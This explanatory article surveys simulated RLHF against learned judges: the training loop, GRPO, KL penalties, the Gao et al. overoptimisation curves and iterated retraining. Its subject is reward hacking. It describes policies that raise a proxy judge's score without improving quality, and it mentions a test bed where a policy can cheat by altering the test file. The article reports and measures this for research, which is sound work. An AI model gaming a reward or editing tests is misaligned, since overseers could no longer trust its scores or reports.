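# Simulated reinforcement learning of language models against a learned quality judge

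## How the training loop works and what is simulated in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard recipe into three stages. Developers first teach a model to answer questions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a second model to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the first model until its answers get higher scores from the second.

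The learned judge only approximates what people want, so the model being trained can learn to produce answers that score well without being good. Studying this with human raters is slow and expensive, so researchers often simulate it. A language model replaces the human raters, and a stronger model or a list of known correct answers provides the measure of actual quality. The experimenter can then plot the judge's score, which training increases, alongside the quality it is meant to measure.

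### The loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and the model whose score serves as the reward is called the training judge. At each step, the training program draws a batch of questions. The policy writes several answers to each one, choosing words with some randomness so that the answers differ. The judge scores every answer, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. The slightly changed policy then answers the next batch of questions.

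Each step changes the policy's weights slightly, and a run takes hundreds or thousands of steps. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran 150 to 250 steps and scored 64 answers per step, eight for each of eight questions. The questions came from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. During such a run, the policy receives no outside information except the questions and the judge's scores. Some experiments keep the questions, answers and scores but rewrite the policy's prompt instead of changing its weights.

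### Where the policy starts

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on examples of questions with good answers. Examples that cover a wide range of requests produce an instruction-tuned model, which replies that the capital is Paris. Developers usually train such a model further on preferences before releasing it.

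Experimenters start from different points along this path. Wang took base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained them for one pass over 2,000 worked arithmetic solutions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with three released instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A released model already has the style its developers trained into it, so an experimenter has to compare the policy with that model before attributing a habit to the loop. Lambert adds that models with a lot of earlier post-training can be much harder to change.

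### Reward models and prompted judges

One kind of judge is a reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a question and answer. Its training data are preference pairs: two answers to one question, with a label for the better one. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

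P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question changes no prediction, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that it does not change the best policy either. A reward model's scores therefore have no fixed zero, so an answer that scores 4 on one question is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

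The other kind of judge is a language model given written grading instructions. Wang's prompt shows the judge a problem and a solution and ends with "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The reward is how strongly the judge favours the token "Yes" over "No", rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues asked for a whole-number score from 0 to 9 and used the average score, weighted by the judge's probabilities. For example, probabilities of 50 per cent for 7, 30 per cent for 8 and 20 per cent for 6 give 7.1, which separates similar answers better than 7 would.

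*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) breaks the verdict up further. Its judge marks each criterion in a list written for the question as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Prompted judges need no preference data of their own, although Lambert reports that they tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of judging. The two kinds overlap, since Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their prompted judges on a stronger model's scores.

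### Judges with and without the answer

The prompt may give the judge the correct answer. The judge prompts in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contain the scoring criteria, the question and, where one exists, the correct answer. With that answer, the judge mostly has to compare the candidate answer against it. A reference-free judge gets only the question and the candidate answer, so it has to work out whether the answer is right or score it by how it looks. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such a judge in practice scores plausibility.

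In a math problem Wang gives as an example, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, which has nearly five times as many parameters as the policy, gave the solution 0.82 out of 1, high enough to count as acceptance.

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge–truth gap is the percentage of all answers the judge accepts minus the percentage that are correct. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong, and the judge accepts 36 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 18 out of 60, or 30 per cent, and the gap is 54 minus 40, or 14 percentage points. If the policy's accuracy is the same after training, and the judge still accepts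 36 right answers but now accepts 54 wrong ones, the false-positive rate rises to 90 per cent and the gap grows to 90 minus 40, or 50 points.

Differences in cut-off and denominator affect any comparison of published rates. A judge that returns a graded score accepts an answer only if the score reaches a cut-off, so the acceptance rate depends on where the experimenter sets it. Wang set the cut-off before training, at the level where the judge accepted 80 per cent of correct answers. Mahmoud and colleagues report a false-positive figure of 19.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini on science questions, calculated as a share of all the judge's verdicts on criteria. It would be higher as a share of the unmet criteria alone.

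### From scores to weight changes

Most of the recent experiments turn scores into weight changes with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the others to the same question:

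advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, their mean score is 0.6. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.045. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.212.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
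| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.41 |

The update makes every token of A more likely in its context and every token of D less likely. B and C don't affect the update. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move any token's probability. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention for the standard deviation matters a little, because dividing by three instead of four inside the square root would give advantages of ±1.22.

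Because the formula subtracts the mean, a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm, but one that ranks answers incorrectly does. If A is the solution with the wrong total of 31 and D is a terse but correct one, the update strengthens A and weakens D, just as it would if A were correct and D were wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences within a group, so scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 produce the same four advantages as the scores in the table. When the answers to a question are about equally good, a slightly higher score for one phrasing can therefore affect training as much as a real difference in quality on another question. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, but this weakens the signal from hard questions on which only one or two answers succeed. If all the scores in a group are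 equal, there is no signal, which is what happens with a yes-or-no judge once it accepts every answer.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

### The KL penalty

A judge is most reliable on answers like those it has seen before, and training moves the policy away from them. Many experiments therefore charge the policy for its distance from a reference model, usually the starting model. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one answer, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the policy and subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The average of this difference over the policy's own answers is the divergence, and it is zero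 when the two models behave identically. With the penalty, the reward becomes

reward = judge's score − β × log(probability under policy / probability under reference model)

where β sets the strength. If the policy has made an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 6.9. A β of 0.1 then takes 0.69 off the score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set β to 0.0001, which takes off less than a thousandth of a point. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04 and subtracts the divergence in the training objective, outside the reward.

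Several experiments leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues dropped it because it did not improve performance in their runs. Wang also trained without it but still recorded the divergence to measure how far each policy had moved. These runs show what a judge's errors do when no penalty limits how far the policy moves. A developer who uses a strong penalty might see less damage, or see it later.

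### Steps and rounds

A step is one update of the weights. A round is one full cycle of collecting answers, scoring them, training the policy and, in some designs, retraining the judge. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps each. Wang's runs each consisted of one round with a frozen judge.

Between rounds, the experimenter can change the questions, the judge and the policy's starting point. New questions keep the policy from training repeatedly on the same set. The experimenter can leave the judge unchanged or retrain it on the latest policy's answers, as Wolf and colleagues did each time. The iterated version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* continues training the reward model on new answers mixed with 10 per cent of older data. The policy can continue from where it stopped, restart from the original model, or start from a blend of the two.

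*DeepSeekMath* makes the current policy the new reference model at the start of every round, which resets the KL penalty to zero. A policy can therefore stay close to its reference in each round and still end up far from the original model.

### What stands in for the rater and the truth

In ordinary RLHF, the developer has human preferences and a reward model fitted to them, but no independent record of which answers are good. The simulations provide one by using a model as a gold judge. Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used its scores to train the smaller judges and later to evaluate the policies. They followed Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a small reward model to imitate a large one. Wolf and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and training judges with 70 or 160 million, and they argue that this difference in size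 justifies substituting the gold model for human labellers.

The other option is to use an answer key. Zhou checked the response to every arithmetic question against a known answer that was hidden from the judge and not used in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is a test bed in which a policy solves number puzzles by writing code and can cheat by altering the test file. It also needs a true reward that is exact and takes little compute, so that the experimenter can trace cheating to particular training decisions.

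An answer key is nearly exact, but it covers only questions with short, checkable answers, and a program still has to find the final answer in the text. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong against the key, and found that the program had misread 17 of them. A gold judge can grade an essay or medical advice, but it is also a language model, and a policy may learn to fool it along with the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated their policies with a panel of three leading models from different companies, which they called a stronger reference but "not ground truth". The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

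Replacing human raters with a gold model, which applies one set of preferences, also removes rater fatigue and disagreement among raters. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about what happens when a policy trains against an imperfect copy of some standard than about how large the effect would be with people as the standard.

### Reward hacking and drift

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Later authors differ on what counts as poor. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor only if training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. *Countdown-Code* applies the term to single attempts that pass the test without solving the puzzle.

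Most experiments with learned judges use a looser criterion, which is that the training judge's score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Many authors call this overoptimisation, though some reserve that word for runs in which quality first improves and then declines. Unlike the threshold in *Correlated Proxies*, the looser criterion includes policies whose quality stayed flat while their scores rose.

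Mahmoud and colleagues observed both shapes in one set of runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The reward from the judge rose sharply, while the reward from the panel rose much less and levelled off. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

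They also measured how often the whole panel rejected criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met. On medical questions, this rose from 39 to 65 per cent over training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

Drift is an unrequested change in style, opinions or other traits that builds up over steps or rounds. Lambert describes a similar effect, called qualitative degradation, in which chat models become wordy, rigid or eager to agree with the user, even where no measurement shows reward hacking. In a small example from one of Wang's pairings, the policy had learned to put a row of hash signs before its final answer. The reward did not depend on that format, and the policy almost entirely stopped using it after step 50.

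Reward hacking occurs when the judge's score rises without a matching rise in true quality, so detecting it requires a gold judge or an answer key. Drift is the difference between the policy and its starting model, which an experimenter can measure by comparing their answers without judging which are better. A policy can drift while its answers improve. Drift and reward hacking can also occur together. If a judge gives higher scores to long answers and the policy grows wordier without becoming more accurate, the extra length is drift and the extra score is reward hacking. KL divergence does not distinguish the two, because it rises with any change in the policy's output, including real improvement.

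## A small reward model trained to imitate a large one

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, introduced the practice of using a large reward model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wanted to know how hard one can optimise a policy against a learned judge before the policy's answers get worse.

The gold judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same instruction, and the one with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which they call proxies. In each run, one proxy was the training judge, and they used the gold score only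 to measure the result. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores so that one point is one standard deviation.

They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy's weights stay fixed. The policy writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence from the starting policy follows from n alone:

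KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the KL is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats this formula as an upper bound on the divergence. The second method was reinforcement learning with PPO, and most runs had no KL penalty.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that one simple formula fitted each method:

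best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of distance, and β determines how fast that gain shrinks as the policy moves away. If β were zero, the gold score would keep rising in a straight line. In the reinforcement learning curve, the loss per unit of distance grows with the logarithm of the distance, so the decline is more gradual. That formula has an infinite slope at zero, and the researchers do not expect it to hold for very small distances.

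For best-of-n, the gold score's slope is zero at d = α/(2β), where the score peaks at α²/(4β). The published coefficients appear only in plots, so the following example uses round numbers, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

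The gold score is highest here with about 150 answers. Generating 22,000 takes about 150 times as much compute and gives the same gold score as generating six, even though the proxy's score keeps rising throughout. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, that distance is 7.4, or a KL of about 55.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to 1,000 answers. The curve then predicted the new scores when they extended the experiment to 60,000, which is good evidence that it is more than a convenient fit. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

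They connect the two coefficients with two ways in which a measure can fail once someone optimises it. One is noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent random error. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then partly means picking a lucky error. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of error)

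If the noise and the gold score have equal variances, half the gain in the proxy score is real. This noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's, but it can't make the gold score fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall, which β describes, mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. This is an interpretation of the fit, and the experiment did not measure the two effects separately.

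KL was a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL for the same gain, yet when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

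### Proxy size, data and policy size

β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, so the peak came later and was higher. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size.

Beyond about 2,000 comparisons, more preference data also improved proxies of every size, and the larger ones generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, they all did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference, while four times as many distinct comparisons helped a great deal. Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of data on α and β, which they could not describe as neatly as the effect of proxy size.

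They tested policy size by optimising policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. They caution that they tried only two policy sizes and may have missed a trend.

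Newer runs suggest that larger policies peak earlier, at least with some judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies of four sizes against prompted judges taught by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. With a judge that reasons before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating near step 130 and the 4-billion one near step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked around step 460, close to the end of the run. With a judge that gives only a verdict, larger policies scored higher. These peaks are measured in steps and those of Gao and colleagues in KL, so the results don't strictly conflict. A larger policy might move further from its starting point per step, although in the 2022 runs larger policies moved less far.

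The curve also implies that, if α and β stay constant, covering the same distance d in k rounds with a fresh proxy each time adds β × d × log k to the gold score. Wolf and colleagues later tried this kind of repeated retraining.

### A formula for the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Their gold judge is a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of ten data sizes, starting at 600 comparisons, they trained a proxy, ran best-of-n on 128 new questions with up to 8,192 answers per question, and recorded the highest gold score across all values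 of n.

That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2 per cent of the variation between data sizes, compared with 80 per cent for the square root of M and 57 per cent for M itself.

The square root of log M grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it from 2.53 to 3.55. Another tenfold increase would add only 0.31.

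Their theory explains where this form comes from. It treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average when N is large. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, they can't help anyone find more than the best of those 2M. A limit K on the KL divergence imposes a second ceiling, and the lower one applies:

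gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. While K is the smaller term, the ceiling is proportional to √K. √K is the distance d in the older curves, so the bound accounts for their early rise. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling.

The 2022 curves show that the gold score peaks and that a larger proxy postpones the peak. The new bound implies that a developer should set the KL limit according to the amount of data, raising it roughly as log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify a limit about 2.3 higher. The bound gives only the best achievable score, though, and does not predict how steeply the gold score falls when a policy goes too far.

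Some of the evidence is weaker than the main fit. Plain log M fits the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two fits. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, which reversed a third of them, the fits dropped to about 95 or 96 per cent. They also enlarged the data by increasing the number of questions from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons each, so the effect of more comparisons is mixed with the effect of more varied questions.

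They also did not train any policy. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of already sampled answers that approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) does report training runs. In the first few passes over the data, training on a proxy sometimes improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on a proxy, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

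### A learned judge as the standard

The main weakness of the design is that the gold model can also be wrong, as an example from the 2022 experiment shows. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it selected a muddled description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but which the gold model correctly scored lower than the sponge, at −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, so a policy that moved from the right answer to this wrong one would have counted as improved.

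Defenders of the method can reply that the gold model does not have to be right, as long as the proxy copies it imperfectly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses a gold model much larger than the proxies for this reason, since human preferences are also too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The paper reproduces the rise and fall with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge, and reverses 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) follows the same reasoning, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model for the smaller policies and proxies and the stronger GPT-4.1 Nano for those near 3 billion parameters.

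The best support comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which ran the loop with people as well as in simulation. It trained policies on the preferences of paid crowdworkers and had crowdworkers evaluate the results. The share of answers that people preferred to a reference model's rose and then fell. A simulation with 13 differently prompted annotators and 25 per cent of labels reversed produced the same rise and fall.

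A single GPT-4 prompt showed no overoptimisation and made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, contrary to the human results, although it agreed with the human majority about as often as another person does (65 against 66 per cent). The researchers suspect that its verdicts were too consistent, which made them easier for the reward model to learn. Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because the labels in the 2022 experiment contained no noise and the gold score still fell. The proxies in that experiment were mostly far smaller than the gold model, so they may have made enough errors to cause the fall.

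The more serious objection is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and made five reward models from each. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, reward models made from the same pretrained model rated that answer clearly higher than reward models made from the other four did. Larger models showed the same gap. An evaluator related to the training judge therefore understates reward hacking. Some errors, such as overrating formulaic answers, were common to all the reward models.

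Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both the proxies and the gold model. In the conference version of the paper, they concede that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A fall in the gold score is therefore stronger evidence of reward hacking than a rise is of improvement.

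Aouad and colleagues reduced the overlap by taking the gold model and the proxies from different families. This only partly solves the problem, because the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that judges' errors can carry over between families. Using a much larger gold model doesn't guarantee a solution either, since Liu and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy could fool their 120-billion-parameter gold judge.

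Raychev and colleagues examined what their gold model rewarded. It was trained on votes on human-written Reddit stories and agreed with 79 per cent of the votes on held-out stories. In one run where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94 per cent of the stories opened with the same line when the gold rating peaked. They also used a different, larger judge to compare policies trained with verdict-only judges against policies trained with reasoning judges, in two settings where the gold model clearly rated the verdict-only policies higher. The larger judge chose the verdict-only policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

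## Four rounds with the reward model retrained each time

Gao and colleagues kept each reward model fixed throughout a run, but developers often pause training to collect preferences on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits this practice to a 2020 project on summarisation and to Anthropic.

Anthropic retrained about once a week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to the latest policies and choose between two replies. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies each time. To check that the gain did not come only from more data, they compared two policies with 52 billion parameters. The first policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models,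 and the second's on the same number, split evenly between early models, best-of-n sampling and policies from the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

Repeating such an experiment with human raters for every variant of the loop would cost too much, so Wolf and colleagues replaced the raters with a gold model. They varied the preference data, the reward model and the policy's starting point.

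### One round, line by line

The policy was Pythia-410m, an open base model with 410 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 AlpacaFarm instructions with answers, which gave them the checkpoint from which every experiment began. Each round then had six steps:

1. The latest policy writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the latest policy is the fine-tuned checkpoint.
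2. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The experimenter decides which older preference data to add.
4. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters trains on the resulting data for five passes. The experimenter can combine it with reward models from earlier rounds.
5. The experimenter chooses the weights from which the policy will start.
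6. PPO trains the policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps, using a separate set of 20,000 instructions.

The trained policy then generates the answers for the next round. Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the training judge and the gold model. They repeated most variants with eight random seeds. One run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor, and scoring with the gold model took another 18.

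They compared ten options for steps 3 to 5:

| Part of the loop | Option | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest | Uses only the newest comparisons |
| | Sampled | Draws equal shares from all rounds |
| | Concatenated | Uses all comparisons so far |
| Reward model | Latest | Uses only the newest reward model |
| | Averaged | Takes the mean score of all rounds' reward models |
| | Worst case | Takes the lowest of their scores |
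| | Weight-averaged | Merges their weights into one model |
| Policy start | Checkpoint | Restarts from the fine-tuned model |
| | Last policy | Continues from the previous round |
| | Interpolated | Blends the last policy's weights with those of its initialisation |

### Old data and old reward models

In the first round, the gold score rose and fell as in the single-round experiments, and dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that KL with all three ways of choosing the data. Concatenation gave the highest gold scores, especially at a KL between 50 and 200, and it already led in the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data. Requiring the sample to contain every instruction exactly once added little.

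Wolf and colleagues attribute concatenation's lead to its larger training set, which grows from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000. The first round was also a weak baseline, because 1,000 comparisons is below the roughly 2,000 that the reward models of Gao and colleagues needed, although that threshold may differ for other models. Collecting 4,000 comparisons of the checkpoint's own answers would therefore probably have produced some of the improvement between rounds one and four. More data can't explain all of it, since the variant that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons improved too. Anthropic's experiment, which used equal-sized datasets, also suggests that newer answers have a separate benefit.

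Combining reward models helped less than combining data. All four options gave similar gold scores up to a KL of about 50, and averaging the scores was no better than using the newest reward model alone. Coste and colleagues had prevented overoptimisation within a single round by combining reward models conservatively and adding a small KL penalty. The result may have been weaker in the iterated experiment because each reward model was trained on a different round's answers. The older models had not been trained on examples of how the newest policy exploited the reward, so averaging diluted the score of the one model that had.

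With larger reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the averaged and worst-case options improved most and came close to concatenation by the fourth round. These two options take more compute, however, because every reward model has to score every answer during training.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

No variant achieved a better trade-off between gold score and KL than concatenating the data and restarting the policy from the checkpoint. Other projects have used the same combination. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) appended each round's data and restarted both the reward model and the agent from the same pretrained agent. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used it for five rounds while tracking a bias.

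Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that trained on similarly sampled preference data but restarted each time improved in every round. Interpolated policies also improved steadily on average but did not catch up with the restarted ones, and individual runs that had badly overoptimised did not recover.

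Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, which measures how varied the policy's output is. Long training concentrates the policy on a narrow range of answers, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy writes. Suppose a policy has learned to open every answer with the same empty phrase. Even if the next reward model correctly penalises the phrase, every sampled answer contains it, so there is no answer without it to reinforce. The preference data also become less informative, because the gold model compares two answers with the same flaw, and its choice provides no information about that flaw.

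The KL penalty did not help such a policy return. In the interpolated runs, it measured distance from the policy at the start of the current round, which was already some distance from the checkpoint. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty would have been too weak to pull the policy back anyway.

Restarting removes the damaged policy but keeps the labelled examples of its bad answers. The new policy starts with the checkpoint's full variety, and its reward model has already been trained on the earlier failures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for a completely new one. A restarted policy's first answers resemble the checkpoint's, so a reward model trained only on the latest policy's answers may score them wrongly, whereas the concatenated data include both kinds of answer.

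The drawback is that each policy has to relearn everything in 6,000 steps instead of building on a good predecessor. Bai and colleagues also trained a new policy each time, but they still worried that low entropy would make their data less diverse, so they let crowdworkers talk to several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

### Why the gains level off

With concatenated data and restarts, the gap between the training judge's score and the gold score narrowed with each round. The improvements became smaller, and Wolf and colleagues conclude that they begin to plateau after three rounds. They ran only four rounds, so this conclusion is based on only one round after the third.

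Later rounds would be expected to bring smaller gains, since the second round doubles the concatenated data, while the third increases it by only half and the fourth by a third. The errors also become harder to find. At Anthropic, the final reward model chose the reply that people preferred in 74 per cent of comparisons between early models' replies, but in only 67 per cent of those from the weekly loop. As policies improve, the two replies in a pair become closer in quality, and each comparison is harder to learn from.

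The formula by Gao and colleagues has the same shape, because the benefit of k rounds grows with log k. The second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The match is only suggestive, because the formula assumes that the distances add up and that each round continues from the last, while the most successful variant restarted every time.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

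Most experiments compare the training judge's average score with the gold model's. Averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, and those errors matter most because training pushes the policy towards those answers. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescaled each model's scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a mere shift or stretch of the scale would not count as a difference. They then calculated

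MMD² = average k(proxy, proxy′) + average k(gold, gold′) − 2 × average k(proxy, gold)

Here proxy and proxy′ are two different scores from the training judge, and gold and gold′ are two from the gold model. The function k measures how close two scores are:

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²)

It equals 1 for identical scores and approaches zero for distant ones, and ℓ sets how quickly it falls. If the two distributions match, scores from different models are on average as close as scores from the same model, so the result is zero.

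For example, suppose the gold model gives half the answers a rescaled score of 1 and the other half −1, while the training judge gives a fifth of the answers a score of 2 and the rest −0.5. Both sets of scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so they can't be distinguished by those two figures. With ℓ = 1, the three averages are 0.69 for the training judge, 0.57 for the gold model and 0.54 across the two, which gives an MMD² of about 0.17. This difference reflects the training judge's very high scores for a small group of answers.

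Within each round, the discrepancy first fell and then rose as the policy moved far from the checkpoint. The rise occurred in all four rounds and was steepest in the first. Retraining brought the average scores close together but did not remove the discrepancy at high KL.

A low discrepancy alone does not show that a judge is good, because the calculation ignores which answer received which score. If the training judge scores three answers 1, 0 and −1 and the gold model scores them −1, 0 and 1, the score distributions are identical even though the rankings are reversed. Reward models trained only on the latest data may have had this problem. Their discrepancy was consistently low in the final round, yet the policies trained against them had lower gold scores than policies trained against reward models that used concatenated data.

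Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a measure that detects such reversals. In a small two-dimensional problem, they sampled pairs from the current policy and counted how often the learned and true rewards ranked a pair the same way. Agreement fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward improved at first and then worsened.

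### Larger starting models

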